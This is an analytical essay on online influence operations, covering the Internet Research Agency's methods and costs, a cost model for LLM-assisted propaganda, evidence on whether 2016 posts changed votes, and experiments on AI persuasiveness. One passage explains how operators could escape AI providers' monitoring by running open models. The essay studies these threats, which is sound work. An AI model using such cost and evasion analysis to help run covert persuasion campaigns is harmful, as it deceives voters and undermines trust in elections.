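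Better machine-written text can also create more work for the officials who have to read it. Agencies may set duplicate comments aside, but they must consider and answer significant points, whoever raises them. A million copies of a template may therefore need only one answer, while a language model can produce thousands of plausible arguments that someone has to check. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) argued that existing safeguards made ChatGPT unlikely to cause new difficulties for federal consultations. That is reasonable for the number of comments, but less so for the work of checking many different arguments.

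Until recently, an operator who only wanted to inflate the number of comments did not even need a template. The comment form on Regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use, asked people who attached a file how many others they represented, and added the number they entered to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one consultation and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. The government removed the question on 4 September 2026.

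## The Internet Research Agency: human writers and the cost of a message

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the best-documented operation of 2016, paid people to write its posts. It wanted Americans to follow its accounts for months or years, and that required more than the large number of messages it takes to flood a comment form.

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) worked from St Petersburg with money from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman nicknamed "Putin's Chef" for his catering contracts. Special counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated it for the U.S. Department of Justice, reported that by 2014 it had eighteen departments, including graphics, two night shifts and a "translator" department for the United States. The translator department had more than 80 employees in July 2016, according to the Justice Department's summary of its charges against the company.

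### Shifts, quotas and pay

Much of what is known about the working day comes from former employees who spoke to journalists. Many of their accounts appear in the second volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). In 2015 an estimated 400 people worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. On arrival they switched on a proxy service to hide their location and received the day's "technical tasks". Each task consisted of a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach.

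One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts every shift. Internal documents that hackers leaked in 2014 set different targets. They required each writer to comment on news articles 50 times a day, run six Facebook accounts with at least three posts a day on each, and send 50 tweets a day from ten Twitter accounts.

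One employee earned about 45,000 roubles a month (roughly $700 at the time), and those who wrote in English could earn up to 65,000 (about $1,000). Managers penalised anyone who missed the quota or copied earlier posts. Another former employee said that the Facebook department paid twice as much as his own, and that applicants had to pass a test of their English, their knowledge of American politics and their hostility to the United States.

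The company also invested in research. In June 2014 two employees toured nine American states with cameras and disposable phones. Staff in St Petersburg read tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans argued online. Managers told the team targeting Americans not to mention Russia, because Americans rarely talked about it, and gave the team lists of American holidays to mark on its accounts. Some accounts used the stolen identities of Americans, according to Fortune (2018).

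### What the accounts posted

The Senate committee gave two research teams the data that Facebook, Twitter and Google had handed over. One team, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, counted the following:

| Platform | Accounts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,841 | About 10.4 million tweets, of which about 6 million were original |
| Instagram | 133 | 116,205 posts |
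| Facebook | 81 pages | 61,483 posts |
| YouTube | 17 channels | 1,107 videos |

About 4.4 million of the 10.4 million IRA tweets were reposts, although the Senate committee called all of them "original creations" of the IRA. Many of the tweets were in Russian. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues noted in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* that the IRA had been tweeting at Russians since 2009 and at Americans only since 2013.

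In the ten weeks before the vote, the IRA accounts that Twitter had identified sent 175,993 tweets, and Twitter classed only 8.4 per cent of them, or about 15,000, as election-related. The 20 busiest accounts in the Oxford group's 2016 study together sent more than 15,000 tweets in a single day.

Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Troll Factories*, analysed tweets from the company's accounts and identified five types of account. Right trolls and left trolls posed as American partisans. News feeds passed on headlines, hashtag gamers joined in word games built around a hashtag, and fearmongers spread alarming false stories. Each type behaved consistently. Using this classification, DiResta and colleagues counted 630 right-leaning accounts, 233 left-leaning ones and 54 news feeds, along with 1,280 accounts that wrote in Russian.

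### How much software did

DiResta and colleagues found that people ran the partisan personas, while the automated accounts mostly tweeted headlines and reposted other accounts. Good Authority reported that some of the news feeds posed as local papers, under names such as "KansasDailyNews", and shared articles from real local outlets. Copying gave the automated accounts professionally written material for free.

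The IRA's Twitter staff also maintained a botnet. In a manual that Mueller obtained, managers described software that posted messages and added followers, and told the staff to prepare messages to push a hashtag up the rankings. DiResta and colleagues found signs that the IRA had bought or taken over part of a commercial botnet.

Software may have sent most of the Russian tweets. The automated accounts that Twitter linked to Russia, and counted separately from the IRA's, sent more than a million tweets in the last ten weeks of the campaign, about six times as many as the IRA accounts. But people wrote the text, and the software that Mueller and the Senate's researchers describe posted, reposted and gathered followers.

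### Writing in character

The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" shows how the writers used a persona. It had more than 216,000 followers when Facebook removed it. In the last week of October 2016 it posted lines such as "Jesus will always be by your side". On 1 November it posted, in capitals, that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it went back to posting about religion.

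The Senate committee called the message about Clinton "payload content" and described the rest as a way of winning trust. This helps explain why only 7 per cent of the IRA's Facebook posts and 6 per cent of its tweets named Clinton or Trump. The cost of a political message therefore includes the cost of the harmless ones around it. If one post in 14 is political, an operator who pays 50 cents a post spends $7 on each political post.

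The writers' English was good but not perfect. The post on 2 November read "Never hold on anything tighter than you holding unto God!" An advertisement warned that if God let "this liar" enter the White House "as a president", then "that day would be a real national tragedy". The page gained a large following despite these errors. They may have put off some readers, but nobody ran an identical page in flawless English for comparison.

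The IRA could borrow from Americans where its own writing might have fallen short, and pictures made by Americans needed no translation. Its Instagram account @feminism_tag took most and perhaps all of its pictures from other users, and it mentioned one slogan T-shirt company 136 times.

### What the writers could do that programs could not

The text generators of 2016 did not reliably stay on one side of an argument. The IRA's human writers sometimes strayed too, but their managers could correct them with instructions that a Markov chain or a small neural network could not have followed. A reviewer who checked one of the conservative Twitter accounts complained that "posts like this rather benefit Clinton than our agenda" and explained how the writer should portray her instead. Another employee was told that the page "Secured Borders" had criticised Clinton too rarely.

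Human writers could also maintain a consistent identity, which Vinyals and Le's network could not. The staff running @jenn_abrams kept posing as the same Trump supporter from Virginia, and the account gained 70,000 followers. Those running @TEN_GOP, which was presented as the unofficial account of Tennessee Republicans, commented on the news closely enough that several members of the Trump campaign reposted their messages. Staff on both accounts also replied to other users in real time.

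The clearest difference was in organising events. Mueller found that the IRA had arranged dozens of rallies in the United States from St Petersburg, and described its method. An account announced the rally and sent private messages to its followers. The employee behind the account then picked someone who seemed keen and asked them to coordinate the event, claiming to have another commitment or to be elsewhere in the country. The employee referred reporters to the coordinator and afterwards posted photographs of the event.

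IRA staff did much of this through a persona called "Matt Skiber". In May 2016 they used it to ask dozens of pro-Trump Facebook groups for help with a rally near Trump Tower. In August, writing as Skiber, they told a Tea Party activist how pleased they were that Trump had posted about "our event in Miami". Attendance at the IRA's rallies ranged from hardly anyone to hundreds of people.

Organising a rally took little text, but every message had to fit what a stranger had just written and what "Matt" had told them before. The sequence-to-sequence models of the time could produce a plausible next reply, but they did not plan a conversation toward a goal, such as getting someone to Miami on 20 August.

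### A rough cost per message

Prosecutors put the monthly budget of Project Lakhta, the larger programme to which the IRA belonged, at more than 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. According to Howard and colleagues, the IRA published an average of 2,442 Facebook posts, 2,611 Instagram posts and 57,247 tweets a month in 2016, a total of 62,300. Dividing the budget by this total gives about $20 a post, which is far more than the writing itself cost.

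Only part of the money went towards targeting the United States. When the U.S. Department of Justice charged the project's accountant in 2018, it said the project also targeted audiences in Russia, the European Union and Ukraine. The American share also paid for activists, advertisements, domain names and proxy servers. The output figure is probably too low. It leaves out comments, which made up most of Savchuk's quota, and seems to cover only some of the tweets. At 57,247 a month, the IRA would have needed more than 12 years to send the 8.5 million tweets that Howard and colleagues analysed.

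Wages give a better idea of the cost of text. The table assumes that 80 employees in the American department earned the top English-language rate of $1,000 a month. It also assumes that someone who earned $700 and met Savchuk's quota worked 20 shifts a month.

| Costs included | Monthly cost | Monthly output | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Project Lakhta | $1,250,000 | 62,300 posts | About $20 |
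| Wages of the American department | $80,000 | 62,300 posts | About $1.30 |
| Wages of one employee on Savchuk's quota | $700 | 3,300–4,300 posts and comments | 16–21 cents |

The $1.30 figure includes the pay of people who made graphics or analysed data, and some of the tweets were reposts that nobody had to write. The lowest estimate assumes that employees met their quota, which they may not have done, and most of that quota was short comments. Even so, a reasonable estimate for the text alone is about 15 cents to a dollar or two per message.

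On these assumptions, wages in the American department came to about 6 per cent of Project Lakhta's budget. The project also paid for work that no text generator can do. It paid one woman in Florida more than $1,000, as much as an English-language writer could earn in a month, to attend two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform.

### Musser's cost model

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) tried to estimate how much a language model would have saved. He used a simple model, with most of its figures drawn from Russian operations, to compare a person who writes every post with a person who reviews a machine's drafts.

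A person who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w*/*L* dollars per post. Musser used job advertisements, leaked documents and journalists' reports to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The cost per post therefore ranges from 6 cents to $1.91, with an average of 44 cents over the whole range.

Generating a draft with a language model costs much less than paying a person to write one. Musser assumed that a short post has about 40 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. At OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, such a post would cost about a quarter of a cent. He allowed up to 2.4 cents in case the operator ran its own model less efficiently.

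Somebody then has to read the draft. If a person can prompt the model and review its output α times as fast as they could write, each review costs *w*/(α*L*). Some drafts are useless, so the operator must also pay for the rejects. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable and each draft costs *IC* to generate, then:

cost per usable post = (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p*

Suppose that writing a post costs 44 cents, reviewing is five times as fast as writing, and generating a draft costs 1 cent. Each draft then costs 8.8 cents to review and 1 cent to generate, or 9.8 cents in all:

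| Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 cents | 11% dearer |
| 25% | 39 cents | 11% cheaper |
| 50% | 20 cents | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | 13 cents | 70% cheaper |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from his ranges, with α between 2 and 10, and found that on average a model started to save money when about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, it cut the cost of a post by more than two-thirds and saved more than $3 million over ten million tweets.

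A quarter is a low threshold, since Weiss had kept about half of GPT-2's comments, though he was writing to a government agency rather than posing as an American on Twitter. Musser's range for the speed of review is less certain, because he based it on studies of programmers using AI to complete code. A Russian employee may need longer to judge whether a joke sounds Texan than a programmer needs to check a line of code.

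The $3 million saving is large compared with the cost of the writing but small compared with the cost of the whole operation. The IRA sent about ten million tweets in nearly a decade, counting reposts, so by Musser's estimate a good model would have saved it less than Project Lakhta spent in three months.

Pay was a large part of the budget, though. Musser cites a report that the IRA set aside half of its estimated $10 million budget for 2014 for cash payments, probably salaries. If every employee had been a writer, a 70 per cent saving on writing would have cut total spending by 35 per cent. The real saving would have been lower, because the company also employed managers, analysts, designers and technicians.

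Operators who do not pay for writing have less to gain from language models. Musser notes that some Egyptian and Saudi campaigns on Twitter automatically posted passages from the Quran. A language model could have made those accounts more interesting but hardly any cheaper. However, his calculation leaves out the value of varied wording, which a model supplies more readily than paid writers do.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could remove the savings by watching for propagandists and closing their accounts. He assumed that each closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. Writing by hand would be cheaper if the company caught one output in ten, but the closures would add little to the operator's costs if it caught fewer than one in a thousand. An operator can avoid monitoring by downloading an open model, whose use nobody can monitor. If the open model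 was 90 per cent as reliable as the company's, even ideal monitoring of the company's model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million tweets.

### Costs that cheaper models leave in place

Lower model prices barely change this calculation. If three-quarters of GPT-4's drafts were usable, the model accounted for about a third of a cent of the cost of each post in 2023, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was 30 times cheaper. Making GPT-4 free would have saved an operator about $32,000 over ten million posts.

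The reviewer's time is a much larger expense. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would still want a person to approve each post. Models have become far more capable since, so more operators may decide to do without a reviewer. With the figures in the example, ten million posts would cost $4.4 million to write by hand, $1.3 million with a reviewer who accepts three-quarters of the drafts, and $100,000 with no reviewer. But the IRA checked its human writers' work to make sure it hurt the intended candidate. An operator with the same concern would probably keep at least a few people to check a model's posts.

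Musser's model also leaves out conversation. It estimates the cost of a 40-token post, but the people running the "Matt Skiber" account had to hold long exchanges with activists, journalists and campaign volunteers. A program that could carry on such exchanges might save more labour on one rally than on thousands of tweets, although the operation would still have to pay for signs.

Finally, every operator needs accounts that survive and that people follow. Musser acknowledges that maintaining them often costs more than producing the content. The IRA's managers told their staff to check the botnet for faults every day, keep registering new accounts as Twitter banned old ones, and make the bots look more real. The company made two mistakes in this work that better writing would not have hidden. DiResta and colleagues found that it had registered many of its Twitter accounts from its own building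 in St Petersburg or from a single address in Venezuela. It also paid for almost all of its Facebook advertisements in roubles, and those advertisements first led Facebook to the operation.

The IRA could sometimes replace a lost account quickly, but replacing its audience was harder. After Twitter deactivated @TEN_GOP, the IRA carried on with a backup, @10_gop, and in September 2017 Donald Trump's personal account replied to one of the backup's tweets. "United Muslims of America" had more than 300,000 followers when Facebook shut it down in 2017, and "Being Patriotic" had more than 200,000. The IRA could have put its old posts on a new page the same day, but it had spent more than two years gathering followers on Facebook.

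## How far the 2016 operations reached and whether they changed votes

The IRA gained hundreds of thousands of followers, and bots sent millions of election tweets. Neither figure shows how many people read the posts or voted differently because of them. Reports on the 2016 election often confuse four measures:

- Posts made, which anyone with access to the platform's data can count.
- Accounts reached, whose feeds could have contained a post because they followed its author or someone who reposted it.
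- People exposed, who had a post in front of them.
- People changed, whose attitude or vote would have been different without the post.

Facebook's widely quoted figure of 126 million people is the number of accounts whose users could have seen Russian content over two years, including users who scrolled past a single post. Twitter counted 288 million views of tweets from Russian accounts in ten weeks, but one person can generate many views. It also reported that 1.4 million users had interacted with IRA accounts, which excludes everyone who read a tweet without interacting.

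*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the IRA reached roughly 32 million American adults on Twitter. In its survey, 63 per cent of Twitter users had at least one IRA tweet in their feed in the eight months before the vote, and about 51 million American adults used Twitter.

### How bots helped false stories spread

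Bots can spread a story to more accounts by reposting it or by getting people to repost it. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) tracked links to 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected 13.6 million tweets linking to about 390,000 articles. They ran a random sample of 915 of the accounts through Botometer, which classed 6 per cent as bots. The accounts classed as bots had posted 31 per cent of the tweets and shared 34 per cent of the articles.

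Six per cent of 915 is about 55 accounts, so a few very busy ones could have had a large effect on these estimates. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of humans, as in the earlier example, the true share of bots was about 1 per cent rather than 6.

Shao and colleagues found that suspected bots used two tactics. They were especially common among the accounts that shared a story in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter, and they tended to mention users with many followers, presumably to get those users to repost the story. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. Ciampaglia said in a press release, quoted by Poynter (2018), that people trust messages more when they seem to come from many others.

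People did most of the reposting and, as Ferrara also found, reposted suspected bots as often as they reposted other people. Stories that bots tweeted more also received disproportionately more tweets from people. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that bots had amplified the stories, but bots may have promoted stories that people would have liked anyway. The finding about the first few seconds comes from the 1,000 most successful stories. If bots shared less successful stories just as quickly, their early support does not explain why these 1,000 succeeded.

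Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), seem to contradict this picture. They studied about 126,000 chains of retweets, from 2006 to 2017, that carried claims checked by six fact-checking organisations. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, even after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. The researchers had removed suspected bots before the analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false claims both spread faster, by about the same amount, so the researchers concluded that people caused the difference in spread.

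Both results can be true because one measures how much of the sharing bots did, and the other measures whether bots explain why false stories spread more than true ones. Suppose that people share a false story 1,700 times and a true one 1,000 times, and that bots add half as many shares again to each. The totals are then 2,550 and 1,500. Bots account for a third of the shares of each story, but the false story is still shared 1.7 times as often as the true one, the same ratio as without bots.

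The two teams also used different samples. Vosoughi and colleagues included only fact-checked claims, while most of the articles in the other study had never been checked. Shao and colleagues add that the analysis of retweet chains missed bots that found a story in a person's tweet and linked to it in a new tweet instead of retweeting.

### More retweets, but not always more readers

A high number of retweets can also come from a small group of accounts. In Germany's 2017 election, one tweet by Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right AfD, received 1,212 retweets from only 266 users. Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues report this example in *Not the Bots You Are Looking For* (2021), which examines whether suspicious accounts helped politicians reach new audiences. They analysed about 100 tweets by four American presidential candidates in 2016 and about 100 by five German politicians. To gauge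 whether a tweet reached new audiences, they measured how many followers the politician gained while it was circulating.

A study of politicians' tweets concluded that social bots "rarely diffuse information to new audiences". Its German data support this: tweets that attracted more bot-like accounts did not bring the politician significantly more followers. In the American data, however, such tweets were associated with larger gains in followers, so the study's general conclusion does not apply to the 2016 election.

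The American result is weak evidence that bots worked. Trump's tweets attracted the most suspicious activity, and he was also especially likely to gain followers. The statistical model did not account for which candidate had written a tweet, so his general popularity could explain both. The same data cast doubt on the claim that bots increased retweets, since American tweets shared by more bot-like accounts received fewer retweets overall.

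### Who had the posts in their feeds

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and used a sample of tweets from the accounts each person followed to reconstruct their feed. They counted links to about 300 websites that they classed as fake news sources, most of which had nothing to do with Russia.

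One per cent of the panel received 80 per cent of the fake news, and 0.1 per cent, or about 16 accounts, did 80 per cent of the sharing. The typical account in this smaller group tweeted 71 times a day, while the typical panel member tweeted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues thought that many of these accounts were hybrids.

Panel members, excluding the most extreme accounts, had an average of 204 links to fake news sources in their feeds in the last month of the campaign. People don't read everything in their feeds, so the researchers assumed that they saw 5 per cent of it, or about ten of these links each. Fake news sources made up just over 1 per cent of the political links in the average feed, although the share was higher for older people and conservatives.

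The researchers also found that people who came across a link that suited their politics were about equally likely to share it whether or not it came from a fake news source. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues that falsehood is more attractive to share, although Vosoughi's team judged individual claims and these researchers judged whole websites.

Eady and colleagues found that exposure to the IRA was just as concentrated. The survey company YouGov had interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign, and the researchers collected the 1.2 billion tweets posted by the accounts these people followed. Using Twitter's list of Russian accounts, they could then count the Russian tweets in each person's feed. Their totals imply roughly the following averages:

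| Respondents | Number of people | Share of Russian tweets | Tweets per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | 10 |

If people saw 5 per cent of what was in their feeds, the average person in the bottom row saw one Russian tweet every 16 months. Most of the Russian tweets reached these feeds through reposts by ordinary users, which suggests that the IRA's writers wrote posts that Americans wanted to pass on. But these reposts mostly circulated among people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

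Tweets from politicians and news organisations also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian tweets a day, along with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

### Did the tweets change votes?

YouGov had asked the same people about their preferences in April and October, and about their vote after the election, so Eady and colleagues could check whether those with more Russian tweets in their feeds had moved towards Trump. They found no such shift. They estimated that the tweets lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They also found no meaningful link between exposure to the tweets and people's views on eight election issues, such as the border wall, or how far apart people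 thought the candidates were.

The IRA also tried to persuade Clinton's potential supporters to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. Eady and colleagues therefore ran a second test that counted these choices as gains for Trump, and again found no sign that he had benefited.

In this observational study, people chose whom to follow, and those choices could be related to later changes in their opinions. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones controls for differences that stay constant, such as education, but not for everything that happened to them during the campaign.

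Because exposure was so concentrated, the estimates depend mainly on the few people who had many Russian tweets in their feeds, and most of them were already likely to vote for Trump. The panel is therefore good evidence that the Twitter operation, as the IRA ran it, changed few votes. It is much weaker evidence of what the same tweets would have done in the feeds of undecided voters, and Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the results could then have been different.

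An earlier study with similar limits, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats twice, a month apart, in late 2017. It compared people who had interacted with an IRA account between the surveys with people who had not, and found no significant effect on any of six measures, including dislike of the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts people followed.

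The study's main comparison was between only 44 people who had interacted with the IRA and 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues cite a large experiment in which targeted advertisements changed people's views on political issues by about 0.01 standard deviations. The main comparison could therefore have missed an effect many times larger than that.

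Bail and colleagues repeated the analysis over about two years, which gave them 213 people who had interacted with the IRA, and again found no significant effect. But they had only one suitable question for that period, about ideology. They did not measure votes, and they ran their main surveys a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the IRA's accounts. Their evidence on who was exposed is more informative. The people most likely to interact with the IRA followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side, and those interactions made up only 0.1 per cent of their Twitter activity.

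Research on ordinary campaigning gives another reason to expect small effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Such experiments compare a control group with randomly chosen voters whom a campaign contacted. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero.

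Some voters may be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the group Working America used early experiments to find out which voters were open to persuasion. In one state, concentrating on those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls and intuition. The IRA would have had difficulty copying this method because it requires surveying both the people contacted and a control group. The average also doesn't measure effects on turnout, and a secret campaign by people posing as fellow citizens may work differently from an open one.

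### The evidence from Russian holidays

One study does report a sign that the IRA helped Trump. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found that the IRA posted about 35 per cent fewer English-language tweets on Russian public holidays. These holidays should not otherwise affect American politics, so they offered a natural experiment. On PredictIt, a website where Americans bet on elections, the implied chance of a Republican victory was about one percentage point lower on the holidays, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher. A second betting market showed a similar pattern.

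The idea is clever because it avoids the problem of who chooses to follow whom. It could also detect effects on people who only heard about a Russian tweet's contents from someone else. But the study covers only 15 holidays, and American news could have moved the odds on any of them. One was 12 June 2016, the day of the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando.

A bigger problem is that the study does not cover the last months of the campaign, when the IRA was most active. Russia's only public holiday between mid-June and the election was on 4 November 2016, and the researchers had to leave it out because they lacked complete betting data for the days after it. Nearly half of the holidays in the study fell before Trump announced his candidacy.

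Betting odds also reflect traders' expectations, which can change even if no voter changes their mind. Traders would have had to react very quickly to a small change in online discussion for one day with fewer tweets to move the odds by a point. Almond and colleagues looked for a similar effect on the early odds for the 2020 election and found none. Their 2016 result justifies further study, but it is much weaker evidence about votes than the survey panel.

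### An illustrative calculation

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 78,000 votes or so, out of nearly 14 million. He would have lost the presidency if he had lost all three. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so about 39,000 switches in the right places, too few for a survey to detect, could have decided the election.

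The following calculation is only an illustration:

votes switched = people reached × share living in the three states × share who voted × net share who switched to Trump

The table uses three ways of counting the people reached and two guesses about how many switched. Its estimates are based on the assumptions that a tenth of the people reached lived in the three states, which is roughly those states' share of the national vote, and that 60 per cent of that tenth voted.

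| People reached | Voters in the three states | Switches if 0.1% are persuaded | Switches if 1% are persuaded | Rate needed for 39,000 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million Facebook users | 7.6 million | 7,600 | 76,000 | 0.5% |
| 32 million Twitter users | 1.9 million | 1,900 | 19,000 | 2% |
| The most exposed tenth of Twitter users, 5.1 million | 310,000 | 310 | 3,100 | 13% |

The estimates in the table range from a few hundred switched votes to enough to change who became president. The most important assumption is the persuasion rate, because researchers have estimated how many people the posts reached but cannot rule out that the net effect on votes was zero. If it was zero, every estimate of switched votes in the table would also be zero, regardless of how many people Facebook counted.

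A rate of 1 per cent is very high for the first two rows, which include many people who had only one or a few posts in their feeds. If someone has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a single post, one in five of the people who see it would have to switch to produce that rate. The people in the third row probably saw many posts, but most of them were already likely to support Trump.

The panel's results can narrow the range for Twitter. On the same assumptions, about 3.1 million of the voters in the three states used Twitter. The top of the interval that Eady and colleagues reported, a gain for Trump of 0.78 points, would mean about 24,000 switches. That is more than half of the 39,000 required but still too few, even if every switch happened where it was needed. Twitter alone is therefore unlikely to have decided the election. There is no comparable panel for Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA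 also had large audiences.

### The hacked emails

The strongest case that Russia affected the result is about stolen emails rather than bots or trolls. Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee and John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published the emails. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in her book *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks changed news coverage and so what voters heard about Clinton.

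WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails on 7 October 2016, less than an hour after the Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. Journalists then had a damaging story about each candidate. The emails included excerpts from Clinton's paid speeches to banks, which she had refused to publish. Moderators asked about these excerpts in the last two presidential debates.

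This route avoids the main weakness of the social media operation. The IRA's tweets mostly reached a small group of committed Republicans, whereas tens of millions of people of all political views watched the debates. Voters also heard about the emails from journalists they trusted. The emails were genuine messages written by Clinton and her staff, so the hackers did not need to write anything persuasive themselves.

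Jamieson's argument about reach is convincing, but it is harder to show how many votes the coverage changed. The recording of Trump, the debates themselves and the FBI's announcement on 28 October that it was reviewing more of Clinton's emails all came within the same few weeks. Nobody can compare the voters of 2016 with a similar group who lived through the same month without the leaks. Eady and colleagues say their findings do not cover hacking, so their null result is not evidence against her argument.

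### Effects on trust

An operation can also do damage without changing votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's greatest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Many people came to doubt that Trump had won legitimately, and the researchers think this distrust may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They did not test this, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the Russian posts from that of the investigations, news coverage and political arguments that followed.

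If they are right, exaggerated reports about the power of bots added to the damage, because voters who never saw a Russian tweet could still lose confidence in the election after hearing that such tweets had decided it.

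## How persuasive newer models are in experiments

The surveys from the 2016 election could not fully separate the effect of a post from existing differences between people who saw it and people who didn't. Experiments with newer models avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who reads a text or talks to a chatbot. But the experiments also ensure that participants see the message, whereas election bots had to reach readers first.

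### Articles by GPT-2 and GPT-3

Researchers first tested whether readers would believe machine-written news. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) compared a New York Times story about North Korea with versions that GPT-2 wrote from a prompt of one or two sentences. Readers mostly could not tell them apart. According to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, readers could spot errors of grammar or fact and still conclude that a story was authentic. However, the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy.

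Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns with probable links to the Iranian or Russian state, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. Each prompt contained the original article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

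In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main points. They also said whether they agreed with the main points on the other four topics without reading about them, and these answers served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
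| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better prompts | 52.7% |

The human writers' articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's by 19, so an operator who replaced the writers with GPT-3 would have saved money but convinced slightly fewer readers. The 52.7 per cent in the last row is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic using the same survey answers that they then averaged. Some of those articles probably scored highest by chance.

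The topics also made persuasion easier. One article stated that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and few readers would have had a firm opinion about that. The survey measured agreement with the article's claim, while the GPT-2 experiments measured views on policy, which may explain why the effects were so different.

### From a message to a conversation

In these experiments people read a text and could not reply to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) measured what a conversation adds. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

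Some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of having a conversation with it. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than its message did, or 41 per cent more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by 10 or slightly more, so a short text achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

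Other researchers found less benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with material made by people. One chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, and a newer one was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

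The prompts may explain part of this result. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, show understanding and build rapport, as good canvassers do, and the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In the Science experiments, a prompt based on similar canvassing methods was less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Models have also improved. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

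A conversation with a model holds a person's attention for longer than a post does. The British participants stayed for nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read. In a conversation, the model can also answer a particular person's objections and make many more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

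Giving the model information about the person in advance, such as their age, party or reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. Models without this information could also answer objections, so this figure does not measure the value of answering them.

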